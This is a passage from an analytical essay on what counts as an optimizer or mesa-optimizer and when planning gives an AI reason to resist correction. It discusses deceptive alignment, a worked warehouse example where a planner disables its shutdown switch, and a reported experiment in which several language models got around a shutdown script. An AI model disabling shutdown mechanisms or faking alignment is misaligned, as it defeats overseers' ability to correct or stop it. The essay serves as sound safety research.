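| To follow memorized routes | Reaches the red door | Probably gets lost |

The second row shows what search adds to the risk argument. The model is still good at mazes, because it works out a new route each time, but it uses this skill to pursue the wrong goal. The third model also fails, but only because it is incompetent. An AI that gets lost when its surroundings change is much less worrying than one that still finds its way to a place nobody wanted it to go. However, a trained model can fail like the second model without containing a search, because it only has to behave as if it pursued the wrong goal. Policies in small grid worlds behave this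 way in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025).

Hubinger defends a definition in terms of internal workings because all three models look the same in training. In the interview, Filan objected that training selects networks for their behavior, so a behavioral definition should make it easier to predict what training will produce. Hubinger agreed that training rewards behavior, but answered that we can't tell from behavior in training which of the models we have. Which one we get depends on the training method's inductive biases, its tendency to favor some kinds of network over others that score equally well. To reason about those biases, we need to know what an optimizer looks like inside, for example how simple it is. This is a good reason to study mechanisms, but it doesn't show that search is the mechanism that matters.

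Searching with the wrong objective can send an agent to the wrong place, but it can also give the agent a reason to resist correction, which the ball does not have. Hubinger's version of the maze has a green arrow at the exit instead of a red door. Suppose a model searches for ways to reach green arrows, using the information that it is in training and that training favors models that reach the exit. If it went for the arrow when the arrow was somewhere other than the exit, training would change its objective. Its best plan for reaching many arrows in the long run is therefore to go to the exit until nobody is correcting it, and then go for the arrows. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment.

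Here the model protects its objective from retraining because its own search selects that action. For this to happen, the model also has to represent that it is in training and what training would do to it, and its objective has to cover arrows in future mazes. If the objective is only to find the shortest route to the arrow in the present maze, protecting it from retraining does nothing to achieve it.

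Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they are ultimately worried about optimization toward "some coherent but unsafe objective". They assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. It may not be sufficient, since a program that searches at each step for the quickest way to whichever object it noticed last would search constantly without pursuing any consistent goal. It may not be necessary either, since Grace's house-tidying machine steadily makes one house tidier using only reflexes.

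### Harmless searches

A navigation app compares routes by their estimated travel time and picks the fastest, so it fully meets the 2019 definition. It finds a way around a closed road, but it does nothing to stop a user from deleting it. Programs that schedule flights or solve equations numerically are much the same. Defining an optimizer as a system that searches using an objective it represents excludes the ball but still includes these programs, so the second premise of the three-step argument, that optimizers resist correction, is still false.

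Programmers wrote the app's objective, whereas nobody chose the objective of a mesa-optimizer. This difference alone doesn't make a mesa-optimizer dangerous, because a learned objective can also be wrong but harmless. Suppose a company trains a network to find routes, using data from a town where the fastest route always has the fewest turns. In another town, the network might search very competently for routes with few turns and send drivers on slow routes. The drivers would complain, and the company would replace the network.

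Hubinger and colleagues say they are particularly concerned about optimizers whose objectives and search procedures generalize to the real world. They also worry that a search might select extreme actions far outside what its designers intended. These conditions exclude the route finder, which can only output routes, however powerful its search is. They also explain most of the danger, because a search through everything a computer with internet access could do may return something much more harmful than a route.

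### Optimizers that may not search

The definition may also be too strict, because it requires an explicitly represented objective. One commenter asked whether humans are a central example of optimizers under it. People consider options and compare them, but it is far from clear that the brain stores one objective that scores them all. If it doesn't, the definition excludes humans, the paper's own example for explaining mesa-optimization. That would be a serious failure, since humans plan against people who try to stop them and are the best evidence we have that capable systems sometimes do this.

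Advanced AI might be like humans in this respect. The same discussion suggested that this may depend on how developers make progress. If they mostly enlarge simply designed networks and train them with more computing power, the networks may represent objectives roughly as humans do. Objectives should be easier to find in systems that developers assemble from parts with assigned roles. Developers have relied heavily on enlarging networks, so it would be risky to treat the absence of an explicit objective as a sign of safety.

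The program that differentiates a function and solves for the point where the slope is zero causes difficulties here, as it did for Flint. It contains an objective and returns the best answer, but it evaluates at most one candidate, and arguably none. The reader who proposed this example also pointed out that many algorithms are hybrids. For instance, a standard way to compute the eigenvalues of a matrix breaks the problem into smaller ones and solves each by repeated improvement, but the procedure that links the small problems isn't a search. If an AI reasons like this, someone could find every search inside it, approve of every objective, and still not know what outcome the whole system is moving toward.

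Abram Demski, who came up with the bottle cap example in a conversation with Filan, distinguishes selection from control. A selection system can examine many candidates and keep the best one, while a control system has to act in the world as it goes and gets only one attempt. A controller may use selection, for example by comparing plans before it moves, but it doesn't have to. Requiring an internal search therefore leaves out controllers such as a thermostat, which turns on the heating without evaluating what would happen if it left it off.

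Controllers that don't compare options can still be formidable. Many homing missiles follow a rule called proportional navigation, which makes the missile turn at a rate proportional to how fast the direction to its target is changing. A missile that follows this rule can hit an aircraft whose pilot is doing everything possible to avoid it, without comparing possible paths. Such a missile is not an AI that resists correction, but it shows that a system can overcome an intelligent opponent's efforts without an internal search. Finding no search in an AI would therefore not be enough to call it safe.

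Shah dislikes the 2019 definition and usually uses "mesa-optimization" more loosely, to mean that running the trained model produces a computation that does "reasoning". This looser definition would cover people, and perhaps any AI that could outwit them. But reasoning would be harder to check for than a search, and Filan wanted a definition that people could check.

A network can also learn to predict which moves a separate search program would choose, and after enough examples it may choose well in a single pass, without searching. It might be hard to tell from such a network's behavior whether it has learned to search or has learned a very large number of good rules of thumb. Several groups have therefore examined the internal workings of trained networks.

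### Gradient descent inside a transformer

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next item in artificial sequences. In the simplest task, a fixed rule turns each item into the next, with some random noise. Every sequence has its own randomly chosen rule, so a network gains nothing by memorizing rules. It has to infer the rule from the part of the sequence it has seen.

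A version with single numbers shows how a network could do this. Suppose the sequence so far is 1, 2, 4 and the network must find a multiplier φ that takes each number to the next. It can measure how badly a multiplier fits by

½(2 − φ × 1)² + ½(4 − φ × 2)²

The slope of this function is 5φ − 10. If we start at φ = 0 and repeatedly subtract a tenth of the slope, φ becomes 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. The predicted next number is 4, then 6, then 7, approaching the right answer, 8.

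Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a single simplified attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, can carry out one such step. When they trained a one-layer network, it learned to do this almost exactly. In deeper simplified networks, they could replace the 3,200 parameters in each attention head with 16 numbers and lose almost no accuracy. Standard seven-layer transformers predicted about as well as seven steps of a more elaborate version of the same method.

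This is strong evidence that training can install an optimization algorithm that nobody programmed. Whether it satisfies the 2019 definition is less clear, because the network follows the slope of an objective without obviously storing the objective itself. But the finding has almost no bearing on danger, because this mesa-optimizer is roughly as threatening as the ball. Von Oswald and colleagues call it a toy model, and the algorithm they found solves equations. It searches over multipliers, and its only output is a prediction of the next item.

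### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess is closer to what people worry about, because a good player has to consider what will happen after a move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which normally combines a neural network with an ordinary search program that explores sequences of moves. The researchers removed the search program and kept only the network that proposes moves, which processes the board once per move. It still earns a rating above 2,600 on the website Lichess.

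The researchers wanted positions that a player can't easily solve by habit. They started with 900,000 puzzles, dropped those that a weaker network could solve, and kept only those that Leela got right, which left about 22,500. In a typical puzzle, Leela makes the first move, the opponent makes the second, and Leela makes the third. If Leela looks ahead, information about the third move should affect its choice of the first.

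To test this, they altered each position slightly, for example by adding a piece, and recorded the network's internal activity. They then copied the activity for one square at a time into the network while it processed the original position. For most squares, this made little difference. But when they replaced the activity for the square where the third move would land, in one of the middle layers, the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Apart from the altered square and the one where the first move lands, even the most influential of the other squares lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50 percent to about 37 percent.

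They also found a component that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Deleting one number in this component reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier that read the network's internal activity predicted the third move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for the same kind of classifier on an untrained copy.

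So the network does look ahead, at least in hard positions. A search would also have to compare several lines of play, and Jenner and colleagues say that they did not test whether Leela does this. Cruz (2025) addresses part of this question in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, with evidence that the network considers more than one sequence of moves and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it looks ahead varies a lot with the position. These findings bring Leela much closer to the 2019 definition, though nobody has identified a stored objective that ranks the sequences.

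Later work on the same network raises a harder problem for predicting behavior from an internal search. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped after each of its layers. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer favored the correct move but the network's final output was a different one. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had described was working normally in these puzzles, nearly half of which ended in checkmate. However, late layers increasingly favored protecting the king and avoiding sacrifices, and this overrode the solution. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the network's activity away from these preferences, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had missed.

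Hubinger and colleagues wrote that a mesa-optimizer's behavior depends on its mesa-objective because the search computes the behavior directly. In Leela, the search-like part computes one answer, but the rest of the network sometimes gives another. Anyone who found the look-ahead and concluded that Leela always plays the winning line it sees would have been wrong thousands of times. The override made Leela more cautious, and habits might similarly restrain another AI's plans. But the opposite could also happen. In another network, a search might find the action people want and a habit from training might replace it with a worse one.

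None of these chess results suggests that Leela is dangerous. The network can output only chess moves, and its developers wanted it to win at chess.

### Planning in a box-pushing game

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error. The agent was "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no component for predicting what its moves would do.

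They define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on them. To look for plans, they trained simple classifiers to predict, from the agent's internal activity, the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square of the grid and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Together, the predictions for all the squares formed connected paths from boxes to targets, often before the agent had moved.

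The agent extended several of these paths at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. It sometimes planned an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one because the first was blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, its plans became more accurate.

The most convincing test was to change a plan and see whether the agent followed the new one. The researchers built levels with a short route and a long route, and added signals to the agent's internal activity that marked the short one as unused. When they added these signals to the third and last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8 percent of cases and pushed a box the long way in 80.6 percent. With random signals of similar strength, it did so in 27.8 and 4.1 percent of cases. So the plans guide the agent, but the evidence that it evaluates them is less direct,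 since it comes mostly from examples of plans that changed for the better.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) use another network of the same design to explain much of how such a plan arises. They found 59 internal channels that hold planned paths. Each channel represents a direction and is active on the squares where the plan is to move or push in that direction. When they wiped these channels' memory at each step, the share of levels solved dropped by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent when they wiped the other 37 channels.

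The network's learned weights extend each path square by square. If a path runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases it, leaving room for an alternative. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues used their understanding of this mechanism to improve the network. It had trained only on grids ten squares wide, but after they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a level forty squares wide.

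Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that the Sokoban network is one. They deny that the transformers of von Oswald and colleagues count, because solving a regression problem isn't agentic behavior. The Sokoban network also has an internal objective that differs from the training objective. Training penalized the agent 0.1 for every step, so it should value shorter paths more highly, but its path channels don't represent length. It usually takes the shorter path only because that path connects a box to a target sooner and then suppresses competing paths. Taufeeque and colleagues were able to exploit this to make the network take the longer of two paths.

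This supports the claim behind the red-door maze, that a network can learn to plan well by a standard slightly different from the one it was trained on. It also shows how blurry "explicitly represented" can be. The network's tendency to favor targets shows up in its channels, but its tendency to favor short paths shows up only in the speed at which plans grow, so someone who inspected only the channels would miss part of what the network does. This is also a small network that plays one game, and Taufeeque and colleagues regard it as unresolved whether modern AI agents, which appear to reason, internally optimize a goal.

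The mismatch found in this network is benign and could hardly be harmful, because every plan the network can form consists of moves and pushes on a grid. However long it searched, it could not find a plan to stop someone from switching off the computer. A search can lead a system to resist being switched off only if its candidate plans include ways to prevent the shutdown and the system can tell that they would work.

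## Requiring a world model and plans chosen for their consequences

The narrowest proposal for replacing Flint's definition requires a system to have a world model, an internal representation from which it can predict the consequences of different actions. A system needs such a model to tell whether a plan would prevent a shutdown. The proposal also requires consequentialist planning, which means choosing actions because the model predicts that they lead to a desired outcome.

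Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, suggested something like this in reply to Flint. Ngo preferred to define optimization by the computation a system does rather than by outcomes, and proposed as a first attempt that an agent is an optimizer if it does "planning via abstraction towards some goal". Abstraction presumably means using simplified descriptions, as a traveler plans to catch a train without planning each footstep. Ngo noted that this definition excludes evolution and so probably needs broadening, but preferred a vague definition that was roughly right to a precise one that was wrong.

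A commenter in a forum discussion of mesa-optimizers similarly objected that the 2019 definition covers a harmless trained model that searches for the minimum of (*x*² − 2)², the function in Flint's square-root program. Much of the worry, the commenter wrote, is about "consequentialist optimizers, not generic optimizers". But the commenter didn't want to reserve the word "optimizer" for power-seeking planners, because that would exclude gradient descent, which trains the networks. On this view, planning distinguishes the dangerous optimizers from the rest, and what we call the rest doesn't matter much.

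Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) develops this idea in more detail. A system engages in "agentic planning" if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith's standard case is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. AlphaGo also qualifies, as does MuZero, a program that learns its own model of each game it plays, but balls rolling down hills, bottle caps, thermostats and forest fires don't. The system doesn't need an explicit objective function or any particular algorithm. It only has to come close enough to choosing actions by their predicted outcomes that we can predict its behavior by assuming it does so. Humans therefore qualify, which was doubtful under Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

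### From planning to avoiding shutdown

Planning can supply the reason for resistance that the other definitions lacked. The argument goes like this:

1. The system's world model predicts the outcome of each plan it considers, including what happens if people switch it off partway.
2. The system ranks the plans by how well their predicted outcomes meet its goal.
3. For many goals, an early shutdown makes success less likely, so a plan that risks one ranks lower.
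4. The system carries out the plan that ranks highest, which may be one that prevents the shutdown.

Suppose an AI system manages a warehouse, and its goal is to get a large shipment out by Friday. Engineers may switch it off on Wednesday to change its software. According to its world model, the shipment has a 90 percent chance of leaving on time if the system runs all week. If the engineers switch it off, the staff might still finish by hand, but the chance is 10 percent. The system can leave the switch alone, disable it, or press it. The time spent disabling the switch would lower the chance of success by two percentage points.

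| Plan | Chance of shutdown | Chance that the shipment leaves on time |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 20% | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% |
| Disable the switch | 5% | 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 10% − 2% = 84% |
| Press the switch | 100% | 10% |

The system disables the switch only because a shutdown could delay the shipment, as a flat tire on the truck could. It places no value on staying on for its own sake.

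A ball never makes a calculation like this. If someone is walking over to lay a board across the slope, the ball rolls as it otherwise would until it touches the board. The warehouse system can act on Monday against a shutdown that may come on Wednesday because it has already predicted the shutdown.

The three options follow a model by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad (2026) examines in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. In the model, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make someone less likely to press it, or make someone more likely to press it. Thornley proves that, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably try to get it pressed if it has the opposite preference. Five of the assumptions are fairly standard conditions on rational choice,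 such as not preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The sixth is that the agent cares whether it has interfered with the button only because of what results.

The argument requires more than planning. AlphaGo plans, but its model covers only the Go board, so it lacks what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. A strategically aware planner makes its plans using models that can predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it gained more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. Requiring both planning and strategic awareness excludes the ball and gives a reason to expect resistance, which robustness, retargetability and search did not do by themselves. But what the system will do also depends on its goal.

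### How the goal changes the ranking

If the shipment has to leave on Tuesday, a shutdown on Wednesday can't affect it. The same planner with the same world model then leaves the switch alone, because doing so gives a 90 percent chance of success and disabling it gives 88 percent.

A longer goal has the opposite effect. Suppose the system must run for ten weeks, and each week there is a 20 percent chance that the engineers switch it off for good. If it leaves the switch alone, it has an 11 percent chance of lasting all ten weeks. If disabling the switch cuts the weekly risk to 5 percent, that chance rises to 60 percent. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the legal side of interrupting AI systems, describes the tradeoff that Thornley's theorems point to. The patience that makes an agent useful can also strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button.

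Developers could also bound the goal, so that the system accepts any plan with at least a 70 percent chance of success. Leaving the switch alone and disabling it both meet that threshold, so the system needs another rule to choose between them, such as preferring the plan that changes less. If the developers raise the threshold to 80 percent, only disabling the switch meets it.

Alternatively, the goal could include accepting correction. Suppose an on-time shipment adds 1 to the score and tampering with the switch subtracts 0.5. Leaving the switch alone still scores 0.74, while disabling it scores 0.34. This drops Thornley's sixth assumption, since the agent now cares whether it interferes with the switch. But a more valuable shipment can outweigh a fixed penalty. If the shipment adds 10, leaving the switch alone scores 7.4 and disabling it scores 7.9. The developers could instead have the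 system discard every plan that involves tampering before it ranks the others. Their description of tampering would then have to cover actions such as persuading the engineers to take Wednesday off.

*The Law of Stop* also reports Conitzer's proposal to build agents whose primary goal is to be switched off. Such an agent would have no reason to stop people from using the switch, but if it learned that people shut down systems that misbehave, it might misbehave to get itself shut down.

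Thorstad points out that an agent may also care about things that conflict with seeking power. The same is true of avoiding shutdown, since one of the agent's goals could be respect for human preferences. The argument that agents will avoid shutdown supports a claim about existential risk only if it also holds when the agent's own actions are leading to catastrophe. Thorstad notes that a catastrophe would badly hinder many goals, so an agent that foresaw one might have reason to stop.

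These are real gaps in the general argument, and the warehouse example shows what would fill them. The goal doesn't have to mention survival, but it has to extend past the possible shutdown and give too little weight to what the engineers want. It's easy to imagine a developer specifying the shipment and forgetting to include the engineers' wishes. The four steps don't establish whether training tends to produce goals like that.

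### Do capable agents need world models?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, any agent that is good at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have a world model. This matters because the argument would apply to few AI systems if only a few unusual ones had world models.

The theorem concerns a world with a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks one of at least two actions, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. The agent sees the whole state, doesn't choose at random, and can eventually get from any state to any other. The goals people can give it are sequences of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or choices between several such sequences.

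The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, *n*. The agent counts as competent up to that depth if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. A world model is an estimate of the probability *P* of every transition from one state to another under a given action. The theorem is that the agent's choices determine such an estimate with an error of at most

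√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by asking the agent to bet. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70 percent of attempts, and we want to learn this from the agent without touching the door. We give the agent the goal of trying the door ten times and having it open either at most *r* times or more than *r* times, and its first action commits it to one of these outcomes. With *r* = 6, the door has a 65 percent chance of opening more than six times, so a good agent picks "more than six". With *r* = 7, the chance of more than seven openings is only 38 percent, so the agent picks "at most seven". This switch shows that seven openings is the typical result, so the door must open about 70 percent of the time.

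The estimate gets more accurate as the agent handles deeper goals. For this door and a failure rate of 10 percent, the bound on the error is about 0.22 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error.

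Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can act optimally for every goal that concerns only the immediate result of its next action, without its choices revealing anything about the environment's transition probabilities. So a short horizon can remove both the need for a world model and the reason to avoid a shutdown.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to agents that randomize. The extension to randomizing agents requires a failure rate below one half. Cifuentes also shows that an agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

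The theorem is a strong argument against the hope for a very general agent that knows nothing about how the world works. But it supports the shutdown argument less than the paper's title might suggest. Richens and colleagues state that they prove the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. An enormous table that listed the best action for every goal and every history would meet the theorem's conditions, and we could extract a world model from it by the betting method, although the table would never predict anything.

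The agent's model may also leave out the shutdown. Richens and colleagues note that an agent needn't learn rare transitions well. Suppose a certain action has a 1 percent chance of leading to a shutdown. At depth 101 and a failure rate of 10 percent, the error bound is about 1.5 percentage points, so the theorem allows for an agent that puts the chance at zero. The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, an assumption Cifuentes keeps. This rules out a permanent shutdown, because the agent could never leave the "off" state.

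### A model that an observer attributes

The cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby made a broader claim in 1970: "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system within wanted limits, as a thermostat does for a room. If they were right, thermostats would have world models too. Richens and colleagues object that Conant and Ashby's theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the regulator follows a fixed rule, which could be to take the same action in every state.

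Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the theorem that applies to all good regulators, by changing what it means to have a model. An observer decides which joint states of an agent and its environment are good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good joint states that the pair never leaves once inside. The observer can then treat each internal state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with that internal state in the set. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently with what the agent does and senses, as a careful reasoner's would.

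The theorem applies to a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so the observer must attribute to it a single, unchanging belief, roughly that the door is where it should be. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast it with the interpretation of a detective, whose attributed beliefs would change with each clue and interview. They don't offer a precise measure of how trivial a model is.

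An observer can attribute a model to a ball resting at the bottom of a valley, just as with the doorstop, so requiring only an attributable model wouldn't exclude the ball. The model that Richens and colleagues recover is more demanding, because it has to match the true probabilities, and we can't ask a ball to pursue different goals. AI researchers also use "world model" in several senses. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous", because people apply it to video generators and learned simulators as well as to predictors of what an agent's actions will do. The shutdown argument requires that the system would choose differently if its model predicted a shutdown where it had predicted none.

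### Planning in language models

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it isn't obvious that they plan. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, completes rhyming couplets. In one couplet, the first line ends with "grab it" and the model ends the second with "rabbit". The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that stand for concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had started the second line.

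When they then suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model wrote toward "habit" instead and changed words in the middle of the line to fit. In a sample of 25 other poems, they added the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model wrote a line ending with the added word 70 percent of the time. In the carrot couplet, the same kind of intervention at any other position had no effect. So the model had chosen a final word and then chosen other words that would lead to it, which is planning on a very small scale. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

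Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define planning by two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, and the representation must also influence the words it writes before that one. They reject weaker evidence, such as being able to read a future word from the model's activity, because one could also read the future outputs of a program that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6 from its activity.

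In one of Hanna and Ameisen's tests, a model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" over "a", it must already represent the word "accountant". Among the Qwen-3 models whose internal workings they examined, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, usually got "an" right, and the smallest ones always wrote "a". When they switched off the features for the planned word, the models did worse on such sentences. When they made those features five times stronger in models that had failed, the models did much better. But even the larger Qwen-3 models seldom planned far ahead on couplets.

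Researchers disagree about how common rhyme planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of it in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) finds that one can read the coming rhyme from the activity of many models, more easily in larger ones, but that only Gemma-3-27B relies on this information at the line break. The disagreement is probably due in part to the studies' different standards of evidence.

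Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, looked for longer plans in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained small networks to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity at each point in the reasoning, across 12 kinds of task. One task was to say whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. Prediction accuracy stayed near 50 percent, no better than guessing, until the model had counted the last digit, and then rose above 90 percent. On easier questions, early activity sometimes contained a rough guess at the answer. Xu and colleagues conclude that these models mostly work one step at a time and have no precise overall plan before they start writing.

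An unsuccessful search for hidden plans can be hard to interpret. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tested whether a model's activity reveals where an option it didn't choose would have led. Sion built pairs of small symbolic worlds that called for the same choice but differed in which of two rejected options continued further. A decoder identified that option 52.1 percent of the time, which isn't clearly better than chance. Sion stresses that this doesn't show the model lacked the information, because the decoder may have missed it.

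This is weak evidence about the kind of planning that the shutdown argument depends on. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the rhyme result as planning "over the span of a single line". The plan ends once the model has written "rabbit". The model was aiming for a word in its own text, and the experiment didn't require it to predict what people would do, let alone that they might switch it off. A model could plan every rhyme this way without having a goal that lasts beyond the poem.

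But a lack of long hidden plans isn't very reassuring, because a language model can also plan in writing. If it writes out its next steps and then carries them out through software tools, the plan can be as long as the text allows. Xu and colleagues' result fits this, since the models they studied needed the written steps to reach the harder answers. These studies also mostly used models that were small or old by late 2026.

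Results on written planning are mixed. According to *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), language models remain brittle on planning benchmarks, but planning involves distinct abilities, so a model that does badly on one kind of problem may do well on another. Developers are also trying to add the missing parts. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) calls the usual approach to long tasks "fundamentally reactive" and trains a single language model so that, before acting, it writes down what it expects to happen. If methods like this work, more AI systems will, by design, choose actions for their predicted consequences.

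### Planning for one task only

A system can plan without having any lasting goal. Carlsmith notes that a system can be an agentic planner during a task but have no objectives between tasks, or it can plan only for a single action. The warehouse system with the Tuesday deadline was like this. A company could also build a coding assistant that plans carefully for an hour, hands over the program and then has no further goal. Carlsmith doesn't count a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request as an agentic planner, as long as it doesn't write the plan to advance some objective of its own.

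This seriously limits the argument, but a planner with a one-hour task still has a reason to prevent a shutdown during that hour if it knows one is possible and its only goal is to finish. That reason gets stronger as tasks get longer, and companies have an obvious motive to assign longer tasks.

### Resistance without planning

A dangerous system might also resist correction without planning to. For example, an AI could have a learned reflex to restore its own access whenever it loses it. Carlsmith contrasts planning a trip with reflexively pulling one's hand away from a hot stove, but adds that the boundary quickly gets blurry, since all complex thought consists of simpler steps. As with search, an observer often can't tell whether an agent is planning or reacting. Sion points out that an agent that turns left at a junction may have compared both paths or only repeated a stored response.

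The same uncertainty affects the best-known evidence that AI systems resist shutdown. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the script and kept answering problems between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that the three models they tested stopped resisting once told exactly how to comply.

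Thorstad thinks the original behavior isn't surprising, because the models had been told to finish a task and nothing indicated that the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. A model that plans might have removed the shutdown script because it predicted that the script would leave problems unsolved. But a model could also have learned in training that getting past obstacles to a task is usually rewarded, and have edited the script without predicting anything about its own future. Engineers would have the same trouble switching off either model.

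A theorem by Richens and colleagues implies that a system whose habits worked well across a wide variety of multi-step goals would have to encode a world model in those habits, even if it never used the model to plan. A narrower set of habits would probably fail when people tried something new. If a model had learned only to edit shutdown scripts, engineers could still stop it by cutting the power to the building. A planner that understood its situation might have copied itself elsewhere first.

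## Whether the line between a ball and an agent depends on the observer

A planner and a system that runs on habit can behave alike, so definitions that require planning are hard to apply by observing behavior alone. We also can't tell from a system's behavior what it is aiming at, or whether it is aiming at anything, because for anything a system does, we can name an objective that it maximizes by doing it. If we score an object 1 for doing exactly what it does and 0 for doing anything else, every object gets a perfect score. Hubinger and colleagues credit a bottle cap with the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, and we could equally credit a ball with the objective of behaving like a ball.

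This triviality problem undermines a common argument about AI. According to coherence arguments, roughly, an agent does best by giving outcomes consistent numerical values and maximizing the expected total, whatever it cares about. Some people inferred that a highly capable AI would pursue goals. Shah replied that this doesn't follow, because every possible behavior maximizes the expected value of some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground, which perfectly maximizes a utility function that values exactly those twitches. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Even if that connection exists, maximizing some utility function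 can't distinguish agents from balls.

A behavioral definition therefore needs a rule about which objectives count. Flint's rule, that the target set must be much smaller than the basin, excludes the bottle cap but includes the ball.

### Goals that help to predict

The best-known rule is to attribute a goal to a system only when doing so helps us predict what it will do. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting a system's behavior. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the system is made of. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly.

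Dennett uses the lectern in his lecture room to test whether this rule excludes anything. Suppose the lectern believes it stands at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern would stay put, as this one does. But we already knew it would stay put, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The bottle cap's objective has the same fault, since we can't use "behaves like a bottle cap" to predict anything until we know how bottle caps behave.

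The chess program Stockfish is different from a ball. Someone playing against it can seldom predict its next move, because anyone who reliably could would play about as well as Stockfish. But they can confidently predict that it will win, just by assuming that it chooses moves that lead to a win. This assumption even helps a little in predicting single moves. Dennett notes that most chess positions allow many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have any merit.

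We can predict the movement of a ball rolling down a rough mountainside better from its speed and the slope beneath it than from a goal. If we assumed that it was trying to reach the foot of the mountain, we would wrongly expect it to steer around hollows where it could get stuck.

This contrast depends on the terrain and on what we want to know. In a smooth valley with a single low point, we can correctly predict that a ball will end up there, with far less effort than calculating its path. Physicists likewise predict that a gas will spread evenly through a box without tracking its molecules. If something counts as an agent whenever merely attributing a target to it helps us predict it, then the ball and the gas count too.

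Attributing beliefs as well makes the difference clearer. If someone corrupts Stockfish's record of where the pieces are, it will choose moves that suit the recorded position rather than the real one. We can predict this by treating the record as a false belief. A ball has no comparable record to corrupt, and it follows the ground.

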